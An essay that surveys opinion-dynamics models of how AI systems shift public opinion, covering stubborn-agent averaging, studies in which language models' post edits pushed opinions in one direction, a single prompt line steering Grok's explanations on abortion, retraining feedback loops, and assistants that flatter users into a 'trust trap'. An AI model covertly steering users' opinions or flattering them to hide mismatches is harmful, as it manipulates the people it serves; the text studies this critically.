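Most contested questions involve both facts and values. Whether further European unification would raise incomes is a difficult factual question, while how much self-government people should be willing to give up for higher incomes depends on their values. A well-informed AI could bring the two camps to agree on the first question without reducing their disagreement on the second. But the survey asks for a single number from 0 to 10, so if everyone's answers converged, the results would not show whether people had learned something about incomes or had come to care about the same things.

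## A constant pull from one AI: when opinions shift without merging

Millions of people can argue with a language model about European unification, but until its developer updates it, they won't change what it tells the next user. The model still influences all of them. Researchers in opinion dynamics call such a participant a stubborn agent, meaning one with a stubbornness of 1. They have studied the effects of stubborn agents for decades, mostly with newspapers, parties and broadcasters in mind.

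### One fixed source, or several

Under DeGroot averaging, a single stubborn agent brings a connected population to its own position if nobody else is stubborn. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* that consensus is impossible if two stubborn agents disagree. Everybody else typically settles somewhere between them. In the tutorial's smallest example, one person gives a third of the weight to each of two opposed stubborn agents and a third to their own current opinion, and ends up exactly halfway between the two agents.

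This was one answer to a puzzle that the psychologist Robert Abelson posed in 1964. A very broad class of models ended in universal agreement, so he asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities reported. When Taylor later added mass media with fixed positions to Abelson's model, opinions typically stayed divided.

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who meet at random and move their opinions towards those of whomever they meet, while a few stubborn agents, such as leaders, parties or media sources, never change theirs. When the stubborn agents disagree with one another, the other people never reach consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating because different meetings pull them in different directions. In a society that mixes quickly and has few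 links to the stubborn agents, most people have about the same average opinion over time, but they may still disagree widely at any given moment.

On these results, several AIs with different positions would sustain disagreement, while a single AI would end it unless people have anchors of their own. Proskurnikov and Tempo give an example with four people who start at −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1 on an unbounded scale, where the person at 0.6 never changes their mind. If the other three have no anchors, they all end up at 0.6. If they each keep between 21 and 29 percent of their weight on their starting opinion, they settle at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states in a lemma that, under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, each final opinion is a weighted average of the innate opinions. A person with any stubbornness always keeps some weight on their own innate opinion, so the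 fixed source cannot have all of the weight.

*The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) compares a source that never updates its opinion with one that updates as everybody else does. Suppose each person has 50 acquaintances and gives 9 percent of their weight to the source and about 2 percent to their innate opinion, and that the source's position is 20 percent above the population's average. The paper's formula implies that a source that never updates raises the average by 17 percent. In a population of a million, a source that does update raises it by at most about 0.0001 percent. When influence between people is mutual, the opinions always add up to the same total as the innate opinions, so a source that takes part on equal terms can contribute no more than its own single opinion to that total.

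### What nine models did to people's posts

An AI can also influence a population by editing what people write to one another, without giving anyone its own opinion. For more than two years, until 2026, LinkedIn offered its users a button to improve their posts with AI. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such editing affects the opinions in the posts.

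The study used nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. All have public weights except gpt-5.6-luna, which is proprietary. In one task, the models improved human-written Twitter posts about six topics, including abortion, atheism and feminism. In the other, they turned single-sentence arguments about eight topics, such as gun control and nuclear energy, into posts. The instructions told them to keep the user's voice and meaning. The models received each text with three versions of the request, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and wrote five responses to each version.

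To measure opinions, the researchers built five classifiers for each topic. Each one compares a text with the average of many human texts in favour and the average of many against, and scores it from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together they correctly classified about 87 percent of the Twitter posts and 90 percent of the arguments. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

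All of the models introduced directional biases. On the Twitter posts, for example, gemma-3-12b-it pushed opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it pushed them towards "against". The other models behaved similarly, apart from a few combinations of model and topic with no statistically significant bias, and to that extent the five families act as a single influence.

When the researchers asked the models for a statement on each topic, the opinions in those statements correlated only moderately (0.41) with the bias in the models' edits. The models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism, for example, but their edits moved posts against it. Testing models only by asking for their views would therefore miss part of this influence.

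The score measures the classifiers' confidence that a text is in favour, so clearer writing could raise it without any change of opinion. In one example, a sarcastic post by a feminist went from 0.70 to 0.97 after a model rewrote it as a proud declaration, which the writer might say is what they meant. But clarity alone would raise the scores of posts in favour and lower those of posts against, so it can't explain why both moved in the same direction. The biases also shifted as expected when the researchers told a model to be more liberal or more conservative, which suggests that the measure captures something real.

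The main analysis excludes edits that moved a post to the other side, on the reasonable assumption that few users would publish them. These edits were surprisingly common. On feminism, gemma-3-12b-it turned 61 percent of opposing posts into supportive ones, but only 0.4 percent of supportive posts into opposing ones. For gpt-5.6-luna, the figures were 19 and 1 percent. Some of these reversals look like failures to recognise sarcasm. For example, a post that mocked alarm about melting ice and included a hashtag calling climate change a hoax became a call for climate action. Including the reversals does not change the overall pattern of biases, but the study did not test how many users would notice one before publishing.

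### How a small bias grows

Tsirtsis and colleagues then put the AI between the members of a population that follows the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Each person hears edited versions of what the others think:

xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

In the simplest case, the edit is a linear pull towards a neutral point v:

f(x) = kx + (1 − k)v

Here k is the preserved share, the fraction of the original opinion that survives the edit. With k = 0.8 and v = 0.75, an opinion of 0.25 reaches others as 0.35, while an opinion of 0.75 reaches them unchanged. The paper compares the AI to an invisible neighbour who tells everybody v in every round. With S, W and I as before and **1** a column of ones, opinions always settle at

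x = (I − k(I − S)W)⁻¹ (S x(0) + (1 − k)v(I − S)**1**)

To see how much the network adds, the authors compare the final shift in the average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the average change from editing everybody's innate opinion once. If x̄₀ is the average innate opinion, the one-off bias is (1 − k)(v − x̄₀). If everybody has the same stubbornness, and each person exerts as much influence in total as they receive, then

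final shift = (1 − s) / (1 − (1 − s)k) × one-off bias

With s = 0.3, k = 0.8, v = 0.75 and an average innate opinion of 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.05. In the first round, people give 70 percent of their weight to what they hear, so the average rises by 0.035. In the next round, they pass on opinions that already contain this rise, and 56 percent of it (0.7 × 0.8) remains after the AI's edit and the listeners' stubbornness. The AI also adds its usual bias again. Over many rounds, the contributions add up to about 0.08, which is 1.6 times the one-off bias.

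The factor exceeds 1 whenever k(1 − s) is greater than s. This cannot happen if stubbornness is one half or more, so the network then dampens the bias. The factor is largest when the AI changes very little, where it approaches (1 − s)/s, or 2.3 for s = 0.3. The network therefore amplifies subtle editing most, though heavy editing still shifts opinions more.

The formula also gives the AI's weight in the final average as (1 − s)(1 − k) / (1 − (1 − s)k), or 32 percent in the example. If a person hears only the AI and gives it a weight of 1 − k each time, its position has the same weight in their final opinion. In this model, talking to other people therefore does not reduce the AI's influence if the AI edits everything they say.

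Real edits are not linear, so the researchers also ran simulations with f estimated from gemma-3-12b-it's edits. They used networks from Twitter (about 81,000 users), Facebook and Google Plus, and varied the fraction of users who let the AI edit their posts. In one scenario, 40 percent of users initially favoured abortion rights and average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion rights, but it became more favourable as more users adopted the AI. The shift was largest when the two sides were almost balanced and the AI favoured the smaller one.

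When 60 percent of users adopted the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias across the settings they tried, though a ratio that high was not typical. In the linear model, a ratio of 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The shift can be small even when the ratio is large, since 8.9 times a bias of 0.01 is less than a tenth of the scale. The users were all simulated, as the authors acknowledge when they call for a large user study on a real platform.

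### One line in a prompt

The position an AI pulls towards can depend on a single instruction. X's "Explain this post" feature asks the Grok model to provide context for another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They made the request five times for each post, and Grok returned three claims each time, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, gpt-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

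For pro-choice posts, 35 percent of the claims supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post and 4 percent opposed it. Support was an estimated 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts, with a 95 percent credible interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. The bias changed significantly only when they removed the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant. The posts date from 2016 and concern one topic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other questions. The more general finding that an operator can steer the bias with one sentence seems fairly secure, and the researchers doubt that existing European law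 would prevent it.

### How many camps are left

The paper tracks the average opinion, which cannot show whether camps have merged. Its simulated users start in two camps, with the same centres and spread as the camps divided over European unification. The account below of what happens to these camps follows from the linear model and is not a finding of the paper.

Suppose each camp listens only to its own members, through the AI, and everybody has the same stubbornness. A camp whose average innate opinion is c comes to rest where its average x satisfies

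x = sc + (1 − s)(kx + (1 − k)v)

Solving for x gives

x = (sc + (1 − s)(1 − k)v) / (1 − (1 − s)k)

The term with v is the same for both camps, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

gap = s × initial gap / (1 − (1 − s)k)

With s = 0.3, k = 0.8 and an initial gap of 0.5, the gap falls to 0.34. If v is 0.75, the upper camp stays at 0.75 and the lower camp moves from 0.25 to 0.41. The average shifts by 0.08, as before, but there are still two camps.

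Even if the AI replaced every message with its own position (k = 0), a gap of 0.15 would remain. Because of stubbornness, editing messages cannot bring the camps closer than s times their initial gap.

| Stubbornness | No AI influence (k = 1) | k = 0.8 | k = 0.5 | Nothing preserved (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

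The spread within each camp shrinks too. If the members of a camp listen equally to all the others in it, they hear the same thing and differ only through their innate opinions, so the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.03 when s = 0.3. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between the camps grows from five to about 11 with k = 0.8 and stays at five with k = 0, so the AI moves everybody closer together without making the camps harder to tell apart.

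The floor is also there if the camps listen to each other. If each gives a share h of its social weight to the other side, the gap becomes

gap = s × initial gap / (1 − (1 − s)k(1 − 2h))

An AI that preserves four fifths of every opinion narrows the gap between the camps exactly as much as ten percent of attention to the other camp would without any AI. With both, the gap is 0.27. Listening to the other camp leaves the average opinion unchanged, while the AI moves it towards v.

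Random variation weakens this protection. Suppose everyone's position again includes an independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. With stubbornness s = 0.3, two peaks remain even at k = 0, though the camps are only 2.6 standard deviations apart and the valley between them is shallow. The peaks merge if stubbornness is below about 0.22 at k = 0, or below about 0.05 at k = 0.8. Whether they merge therefore depends heavily on how stubborn people are, and the value of 0.3 used in the simulations is not a measurement. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments with small and medium-sized groups support the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but results from a group that discusses a question for an hour may not apply to people who use an assistant for years.

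### When some people are easier to move

People surely differ in stubbornness. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) shows that such differences strongly affect each person's final opinion, the overall opinion and how quickly opinions settle. The differences can also change the number of camps.

Suppose two thirds of each camp are firm, with a stubbornness of 0.8, and one third are susceptible, with a stubbornness of 0.02. The susceptible people in each camp talk only to one another, perhaps because they spend their time on a platform with an AI, and so do the firm people. With k = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the firm members settle at 0.26 and 0.74, close to where they started, and the susceptible members settle at 0.48 and 0.52. With the same random variation of 0.05, the two susceptible groups form a single peak, so the population has three camps, one of them at the AI's position.

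A third camp does not appear if the susceptible people listen to everyone in their camp equally. Those in the lower camp then settle at 0.33, because its firmer members hold them back. The result also depends on v. If v is 0.75 and the susceptible people talk only to one another, those in the lower camp end up at 0.70, next to the upper camp. There are still two camps, but the split has gone from even to 33 to 67. A survey would show a large shift in the average, which might suggest that the whole population had moved, even though two thirds of the original lower camp had hardly changed their minds.

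Tsirtsis and colleagues tried a different kind of variation, in which people used the AI less the further their opinion was from the middle, and became less stubborn the more their neighbours disagreed with them. The average opinion shifted further towards the AI's bias when stubbornness responded less to disagreement, and when AI use fell more steeply among people with strong opinions. The second result is surprising because less use of the AI went with more influence, and the researchers do not explain it.

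### Assumptions behind the floor

The floor depends on four assumptions, all open to doubt. One is that the pull is linear, so that the edit shrinks the gap between any two opinions by the same proportion. In the simulations with realistic edits, the average opinion always settled, but on the Twitter and Google Plus networks some individuals' opinions kept changing. In a population where everybody has some stubbornness, this can happen only if the AI exaggerates differences at some points on the scale, moving opinions there further apart. If it did so everywhere, with k = 1.2 and v = 0.5, the gap in the example would grow from 0.5 to 0.94, nearly the whole scale.

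The calculation also assumes that people listen to every message, but in bounded confidence models they ignore those too far from their own view. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports that in such models the number of clusters depends on the number of stubborn agents in a complicated and counter-intuitive way. The basic version of these models has no anchor, and so no floor. An AI could have merged the two camps of 500 just as well as the one person in the middle did.

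The conclusion that opinions shift without merging depends most on the assumption that innate opinions are fixed. This is plausible over a few weeks, but over several years people may come to treat the opinion they have reached as their own starting point. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model in which each discussion begins with the final opinions of the last. With s = 0.3 and k = 0.8, each discussion multiplies the gap by 0.68, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.34, then to 0.23, and to about 0.05 after six discussions. Stubbornness slows this convergence but no longer prevents it. An AI that changed innate opinions directly would also remove the lower limit on the gap.

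Out and colleagues find a similar effect on the average when people's innate opinions reset after each period and two opposed sources compete for them. Suppose 60 percent of people follow the source that pushes upwards, the sources always stand 20 percent above and below the current average, and the other numbers are as in the earlier example. The average then rises by about 3 percent per period, from 0.5 to 0.83 in 16 periods. Part of this rise comes from assuming that the sources keep moving ahead of their audience, which an AI with a fixed position would not do.

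Finally, the calculation assumes one neutral point for everybody. The audit of X suggests otherwise, since Grok's claims supported the post more often than they opposed it on both sides of the abortion question. If the AI pulls each camp towards its own neutral point, v₁ for the lower camp and v₂ for the upper, the gap becomes

gap = (s × initial gap + (1 − s)(1 − k)(v₂ − v₁)) / (1 − (1 − s)k)

With neutral points of 0.1 and 0.9, and s and k as before, the camps end up 0.6 apart, further than at the start. Different products can have the same effect. On abortion, gemma-3-12b-it's edits pushed towards "in favour", while Grok's explanations leaned the other way. Out and colleagues show that if innate opinions keep resetting, two equally strong sources leave the average unchanged, and each person's final opinion no longer depends on their starting one. If each source's audience talked only among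 themselves, two AIs at 0.4 and 0.6 would split a population that all started at 0.5.

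## Feedback between an AI and the opinions it learns from

Stubbornness keeps two camps apart only as long as people's innate opinions don't change. An AI can change those too, if its developer keeps retraining it on what its users say. The model's output influences users' opinions, which then become part of the training data for the next model. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. For example, if a site predicts that somebody will like a restaurant and shows them a high rating, the rating may be part of the reason they like it.

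### Predict, discuss, retrain

In their model of predictive loops, Wu and colleagues add a platform of this kind to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Each round has three steps. The platform first shows person i content that matches its prediction fᵢ of that person's opinion, and the prediction replaces part of the innate opinion:

startᵢ = (1 − b) xᵢ(0) + b fᵢ

Here b is platform susceptibility. At b = 0 people start every round from their innate opinions, and at b = 1 they start from the platform's predictions. In the second step they talk to one another under the usual rule, except that each person is now stubborn about startᵢ instead of xᵢ(0). Finally, the platform observes the resulting opinions and retrains on them. The paper's example is a service that recommends videos, podcasts and articles about smoking or a proposed law, and adjusts its recommendations as its users' views change.

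Most of the analysis assumes perfect prediction, which means that the retrained platform predicts exactly the opinion each person last expressed. The platform then shows that opinion back to the person, without favoring any particular view.

It still reduces disagreement. If the network is connected and at least one person has some stubbornness, the process has exactly one resting point for any value of b. If everybody also has the same number of contacts, the same stubbornness and the same b, with stubbornness and b both strictly between 0 and 1, then raising b lowers the variance of opinions at the resting point but leaves their average equal to the average innate opinion.

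The paper's main theorem is that, as b approaches 1, all opinions in any connected network approach a single value, provided everyone's stubbornness is strictly between 0 and 1. Without the platform, the same people would keep disagreeing for ever. Opinions converge because at b = 1 each round starts where the previous one ended, so innate opinions matter only in the first round, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gradually turns into DeGroot averaging.

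### Two camps in the loop

The camps on European unification show how much feedback is necessary. Suppose the initial gap is 0.5, as before, and everybody has a stubbornness of 0.3 and listens equally to the whole population. A round of conversation then shrinks any difference between two people's starting positions to s times its size. At the resting point, the gap that goes into a round has to produce the same gap again:

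gap = s((1 − b) × initial gap + b × gap)

Solving for the gap gives

gap = s(1 − b) × initial gap / (1 − sb)

Without the platform, the gap is 0.15, the same as the floor under a constant pull. It falls to 0.088 at b = 0.5 and 0.021 at b = 0.9, and reaches zero only at b = 1. Most of the fall happens in the early rounds. At b = 0.9, the gap is 0.15 after the first round, 0.056 after the second and 0.030 after the third.

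The spread within each camp shrinks by the same factor as the gap, so the camps stay five standard deviations apart and keep their two peaks for every b below 1. This is contraction by the strict definition. But with the same random variation of 0.05 as before, the peaks merge once b exceeds about 0.35. Exact agreement therefore requires full susceptibility, but about a third of that would be enough for survey results to have a single peak.

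Camps that keep to themselves are harder to merge. If people give only 10 percent of their social weight to the other camp, the gap is 0.34 without the platform, 0.26 at b = 0.5 and 0.088 at b = 0.9. If they give the other camp no weight, the gap stays at 0.5 for every value of b. An echoing platform has no position of its own to pull people towards, so the camps merge only through conversation. The platform makes this easier by weakening the anchors that would otherwise keep them apart.

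This result is difficult to apply to AI. Under perfect prediction, the platform's output is the person's last opinion, so the same equations describe people who have no platform but remember how their last conversation ended. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the effect as memory. If ordinary memory already gave people a high b, the camps on European unification should have merged decades ago. Either people return to their innate opinions more than this suggests, or something else keeps the camps apart, such as a refusal to listen to distant views. Whatever keeps the camps apart might well protect them from a platform too. A platform's effect depends on how much it adds to b, which the paper does not estimate.

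### People who are missing from the data

Platforms also make predictions about people they know little about, and these predictions can connect people who have never spoken. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a short account by two of the paper's authors, gives an example from Amazon. You look at five products and buy a laptop. The next day, a stranger on the other side of the world looks at the same five products, and Amazon recommends that laptop.

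To study such connections, Wu and colleagues let the platform observe only part of the population and use the average of the observed opinions as its prediction for everyone else. If one observed person had started with a different innate opinion, an unobserved person whose b is above zero would end up with a different opinion too, even if that person ignores their peers. At b = 1 the whole population reaches consensus, including unobserved people who ignore their peers. Their innate opinions have no weight in that consensus, because the platform never observed them and nobody starts a round from an innate opinion.

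This version can merge camps that have no contact. Suppose the platform observes only the camp at 0.25 and predicts 0.25 for everyone in the other. The observed camp stays where it is, while the unobserved camp moves from 0.75 to 0.30 if b = 0.9, or to 0.5 if b = 0.5. Few real platforms would miss an entire camp, but the people they do miss are rarely a random sample.

### Oysters and smoking

Wu and colleagues also simulated the loop on two real social networks. One consists of 1,789 connected Yelp users who had reviewed the same restaurant, Acme Oyster House. Their star ratings serve as innate opinions. The other consists of 2,163 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network. The researchers extracted these users' attitudes to smoking from the free text in their profiles.

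The researchers compared perfect prediction with three predictors that learned from 80 percent of the users: the plain average, a linear regression and LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees. With b = 1 for everybody, the variance of opinions fell to about zero under all four within 50 rounds of retraining. When the researchers varied b under perfect prediction, higher values produced lower variance, even though the theorem requires all users to have the same number of friends and Yelp users do not.

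The researchers used real friendships and starting opinions but simulated the influence. By default, they drew both platform susceptibility and openness to peers from a distribution centred on 0.9, which implies an average stubbornness of only about 0.1. The simulations are good evidence that the mathematical result holds with messier networks and imperfect predictors, but they provide no evidence that people behave this way. A person's view of an oyster restaurant is also probably easier to change than their view of national independence.

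Feedback also magnifies deliberate steering. Wu and colleagues prove that if a platform always predicts the same opinion for one person in a network where everybody is connected to everybody else, the effect on the others grows with their own platform susceptibility. Suppose everybody has an innate opinion of 0 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and the platform always predicts 1 for a tenth of the population, whose b is 0.9. If the other nine tenths ignore the platform, the average opinion rises to 0.09. If their b is also 0.9 and they receive honest predictions, it rises to about 0.40, because every honest prediction passes on the part of the rise that has already occurred. An auditor who checked only the predictions for those nine tenths would find nothing wrong.

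### Assistants that hold people to their past

A personal assistant learns from one user at a time, and the feedback then works differently. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values, a running average of the values the user has held so far, and pulls the user towards that picture. The user also learns from circumstances, which change over time. Let p be the strength of the assistant's pull, q the rate at which it updates its picture, and l the rate at which the user learns. If circumstances drift at a constant speed, the user trails behind them by

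(p + q) / (q × l) steps

With the paper's default values, p = q = 0.1 and l = 0.05, the user's lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant. The assistant's estimate of the user trails them by only 1/q, or ten steps, however strongly it influences them. People in the model stop using an assistant when it misjudges them, but this one seldom does, because it and the user fall behind together. The paper calls this a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch.

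Simulations of 1,000 people with assistants gave similar results when circumstances changed suddenly. The stronger the assistant's pull, the longer people took to recover, and the delay grew sharply when p was above 0.25 and q was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme change, people whose assistants pulled weakly soon adapted, but those whose assistants had a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using them throughout.

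The researchers connect this with value lock-in, a term they take from the philosopher William MacAskill. Lock-in has nearly the opposite effect on two camps from collapse, though the two are easy to confuse, because an assistant that holds each user to their own past holds members of opposite camps to different pasts. In the paper's theorem on "normative mode collapse", social influence merges opinions, and the assistants only slow the merging. With the default values and two linked groups, the part of the distance to the resting point that closes most slowly shrinks by about 5 percent per step with assistants and about 15 percent without them.

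Slower merging is not always a benefit. The theorem assumes that different values suit the two groups' circumstances, so a merger leaves both worse off. If one group's values are out of date, its assistants preserve a mistake. The model measures how well values suit current circumstances, and the researchers acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a healthy change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights, which strong anchoring might usefully resist.

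### When personal assistants share a direction

Actual assistants do not adapt to their users without limit. Their developers also train them towards values that are the same for everybody, and an appendix to the paper adds this to the model. The assistant's picture of its user now drifts at rate c towards a fixed set of developer-defined values. At rest, its pull on the user towards those values has the strength

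p × c / (q + c)

Take two groups that have no contact with each other, whose circumstances favour +1 and −1, and a developer whose values are at 0. The groups settle at

± l / (l + pc / (q + c))

With c = 0.1 and the default values for the rest, that is ±0.5. The developer's values have brought the groups halfway to each other, even though the groups never talk. But the pull can never be stronger than p, so no developer could bring them closer than about ±0.33. The pull is also weaker when the assistant learns quickly about its user (a high q). The developer's values constantly pull both groups towards a neutral point, but the gap can't close completely because the groups keep learning different things from their circumstances.

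In another appendix, the assistants learn from one another, as they may do when developers train models on AI-generated text. The researchers simulate two people who have no contact but whose assistants exchange data. When the exchange is much faster than the assistants' learning from their users, the assistants agree with each other more than with their users. Applied to the two groups above, with an exchange rate of 0.1 and no developer-defined values, the equations put the users at about ±0.43. The users are moving towards the average of their own values, a point nobody chose, which reaches each of them through the other's assistant.

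Both routes leave a minimum level of disagreement, but that minimum may be unstable. In a further extension of the paper's model, norms and institutions follow the population's average values. The paper applies this to a single shared environment, where anchored users slow down their institutions and then learn less from them, a pattern it calls "double stagnation". The same feedback could bring two groups together. If a common school system or legal code moved both groups' circumstances towards the overall average, +1 and −1 would approach each other, and eventually nothing in the model would hold the groups apart. This is the societal version of a changing innate opinion. It would take decades, and the model does not include generations replacing one another.

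### Confidence without new evidence

Feedback can also make people overconfident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines "lock-in" as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs in a whole population. In its Bayesian model, lock-in has two causes, a feedback loop and too much trust in the AI.

A small example shows how the two work together. A hundred people each measure the same quantity once, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A model learns all hundred results and reports their average, which will typically be off by about 0.1. Everybody would be right to adopt it. Now suppose people tell the model their new beliefs, the model reports the average again, and people mistake this second report for a hundred new measurements. After ten such rounds, they put their uncertainty at about 0.03, but the average is still off by 0.1 because nobody has measured anything new. One more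 genuine measurement would then move a person's belief by only a thousandth of the difference between the two.

Nearly all the variety in this example disappears in the first round, long before the false confidence builds up. In the paper's simulations, diversity also fell visibly well before lock-in. Falling diversity could therefore be a useful early warning, but it is an ambiguous one, because the first round in the example was also the round in which people really learned something.

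The paper also examines WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT. It finds losses of conceptual diversity that coincided with the release of new model versions, and describes this as partial support for the hypothesis. "Partial" seems right, because a new version may attract different users or different tasks, and a rise in requests for computer code would narrow the range of concepts without anybody changing their mind. Conversations also contain only a little of what people believe. The timing fits a feedback loop, but a study would have to follow the same people and the same questions through successive models to show that one exists.

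### How a minority drops out of the training data

Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) describes how knowledge could be lost even without false confidence. Language models tend to produce material from the centre of the range they learned from. In Peterson's model, people can either sample the full range of knowledge or get the central part from an AI at a discount, and what they find shapes public beliefs. With a 20 percent discount, those beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount.

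The model includes the main argument against its own conclusion, which is that people, unlike a language model that cannot choose its training data, can decide that rare knowledge is worth the extra effort and look for it. Whether they do depends on whether they notice that something is missing. A biologist whose experiment fails may notice quickly, but a voter who has never met a good argument for the other side may not.

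"The centre" is also an awkward idea when opinion has two peaks, because almost nobody writes from the midpoint. A model is more likely to repeat the larger camp's view than to invent a compromise, much as the models in *Demographic Pluralism* concentrated on the most popular survey answer. Suppose that 55 percent of the texts on European unification are in favour and 45 percent against. If each model writes for each side in proportion to the square of its share, and the next model learns only from that output, the share against falls to 40, 31, 17, 4 and 0.2 percent over five generations, without any text moving towards the middle.

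Of the forms of feedback considered here, this one comes closest to a real collapse, because it removes the smaller camp instead of bringing the camps closer together. The others leave the camps' relative sizes unchanged. This form is also the easiest to slow down. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models degrade when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but that the error stays bounded when the output is added to the original data. If each model in the example learns from the original texts plus an equal quantity of output from every previous model, texts against unification still make up about 34 percent of the data after five generations. Their share would keep falling, because the bias towards the larger side is systematic and more data does not average it out, but it would fall more slowly with each generation.

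People's independent views have a stronger effect. As long as people outside the loop keep writing, the minority's share shrinks but doesn't fall to zero. If half the texts in each generation come from the model and half from people who remain split 55 to 45, the minority's share stops falling at about 31 percent.

### Content that depends on the camp

Some platforms work against consensus. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence*, Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) model people with no stubbornness, who would come to agree through conversation if left alone. To get their attention, the platform shows each person content from whichever of two media outlets, one on the left and one on the right, is closer to that person's current opinion, and this content draws people's opinions apart.

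In the version with two people, or two well-mixed camps, the outlets are at 0 and 1, and the platform pulls on each camp R times as strongly as the other camp does. If the camps start equally far from the middle, the equation gives a final gap between them of R/(R + 2). For the camps on European unification, which start 0.5 apart, the final gap is 0.09 when R = 0.2, 0.5 when R = 2 and 0.8 when R = 8. A strong platform therefore leaves people further apart than they started, and even a weak one prevents a complete merger, although nobody in this model has an innate opinion to return to.

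Camps that start at unequal distances from the middle can still collapse into one. If one starts at 0.4, the other at 0.95, and R = 0.2, conversation pulls the moderate camp past 0.5 before the platform can hold it back. The platform then classes everyone as right-leaning and shows them all the same outlet, and the whole population ends up at 1, which is more extreme than anyone was at the start. With R = 8, the moderate camp never crosses the middle and the disagreement lasts, so weak personalization is the greater danger to pluralism in such a population.

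Candogan and colleagues prove that large, densely connected networks with two groups behave approximately like the two-person version. Their main predictions also held in simulations on a network of liberal and conservative political blogs. When they added a third, moderate outlet and let the platform classify more people as moderate, final polarization was lower.

Personalization protects disagreement in the model with two media outlets because the outlets' positions are fixed. A camp that drifts towards the middle keeps hearing from the same distant outlet until it crosses the middle. The personalizing platform that Wu and colleagues describe instead changes its content to follow its users' opinions, so the content converges when they do.

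An AI assistant probably combines a common answer with a personal one. It may know nothing about a new user and give the answer it would give to anybody, and then adapt as it learns what this user thinks. Let z be the personal share, so that the prediction for each person is z parts that person's last opinion and 1 − z parts the population's average. If the camps have no contact, the equations of Wu and colleagues then give

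gap = (1 − b) × initial gap / (1 − bz)

and if they mix fully,

gap = s(1 − b) × initial gap / (1 − sbz)

The table applies both formulas to the two camps, with a stubbornness of 0.3.

| Personal share of the prediction | No contact, b = 0.5 | No contact, b = 0.9 | Full mixing, b = 0.5 | Full mixing, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (z = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.088 | 0.021 |
| Half (z = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.017 |
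| None (z = 0) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.015 |

Personalization makes little difference to people who already talk across the divide, because their conversations account for most of the convergence in their opinions. For camps that have no contact, it almost entirely determines how far apart they remain. At b = 0.9, a fully personal assistant leaves the gap at 0.5, but one that is half personal reduces it to 0.09. These camps seem the most likely to stay apart in a model without AI, but they can receive a common answer from an assistant even though they don't hear their opponents' arguments.

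The table assumes that both camps use the same system. ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists competing platforms, and people who use several of them, among the open questions. In one simple case, each camp has its own platform, which learns only from its own users and so predicts that camp's average. The gap between camps without contact then stays at 0.5, even if neither platform personalizes anything. But if both platforms train on the same public text, each learns the average across both camps, and having two platforms makes no difference.

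## Tipping points, sudden merging and lasting effects

In the averaging models, a slightly stronger pull from an AI brings two camps slightly closer together, and stubborn people drift back when the pull stops. Some decisions don't allow such gradual movement. In Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, for example, people could vote to leave or to remain, but not 45 percent for leaving. If people have to pick one option and tend to pick whichever looks more popular, a small increase in an outside influence can make nearly all of the other option's supporters switch at once, and they may not switch back when the influence ends.

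### How conformity produces a jump

Let q be the balance of opinion between two options, from −1 (everybody supports the second) to 1 (everybody supports the first). A 60–40 majority for the first option is then a balance of 0.2. From time to time each person looks at the balance and chooses again, picking the first option with probability

P = ½(1 + tanh[c(q + h)])

Here tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. Conformity strength c measures how strongly people follow the majority they see. The bias field h is a constant push on everybody towards the first option, or towards the second if h is negative. An AI that everyone consults and that favours one option would be such a push. The population settles when people's choices reproduce the balance they are looking at:

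q = tanh[c(q + h)]

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. They call it a mean-field equation because each atom or person responds to the average of the whole group.

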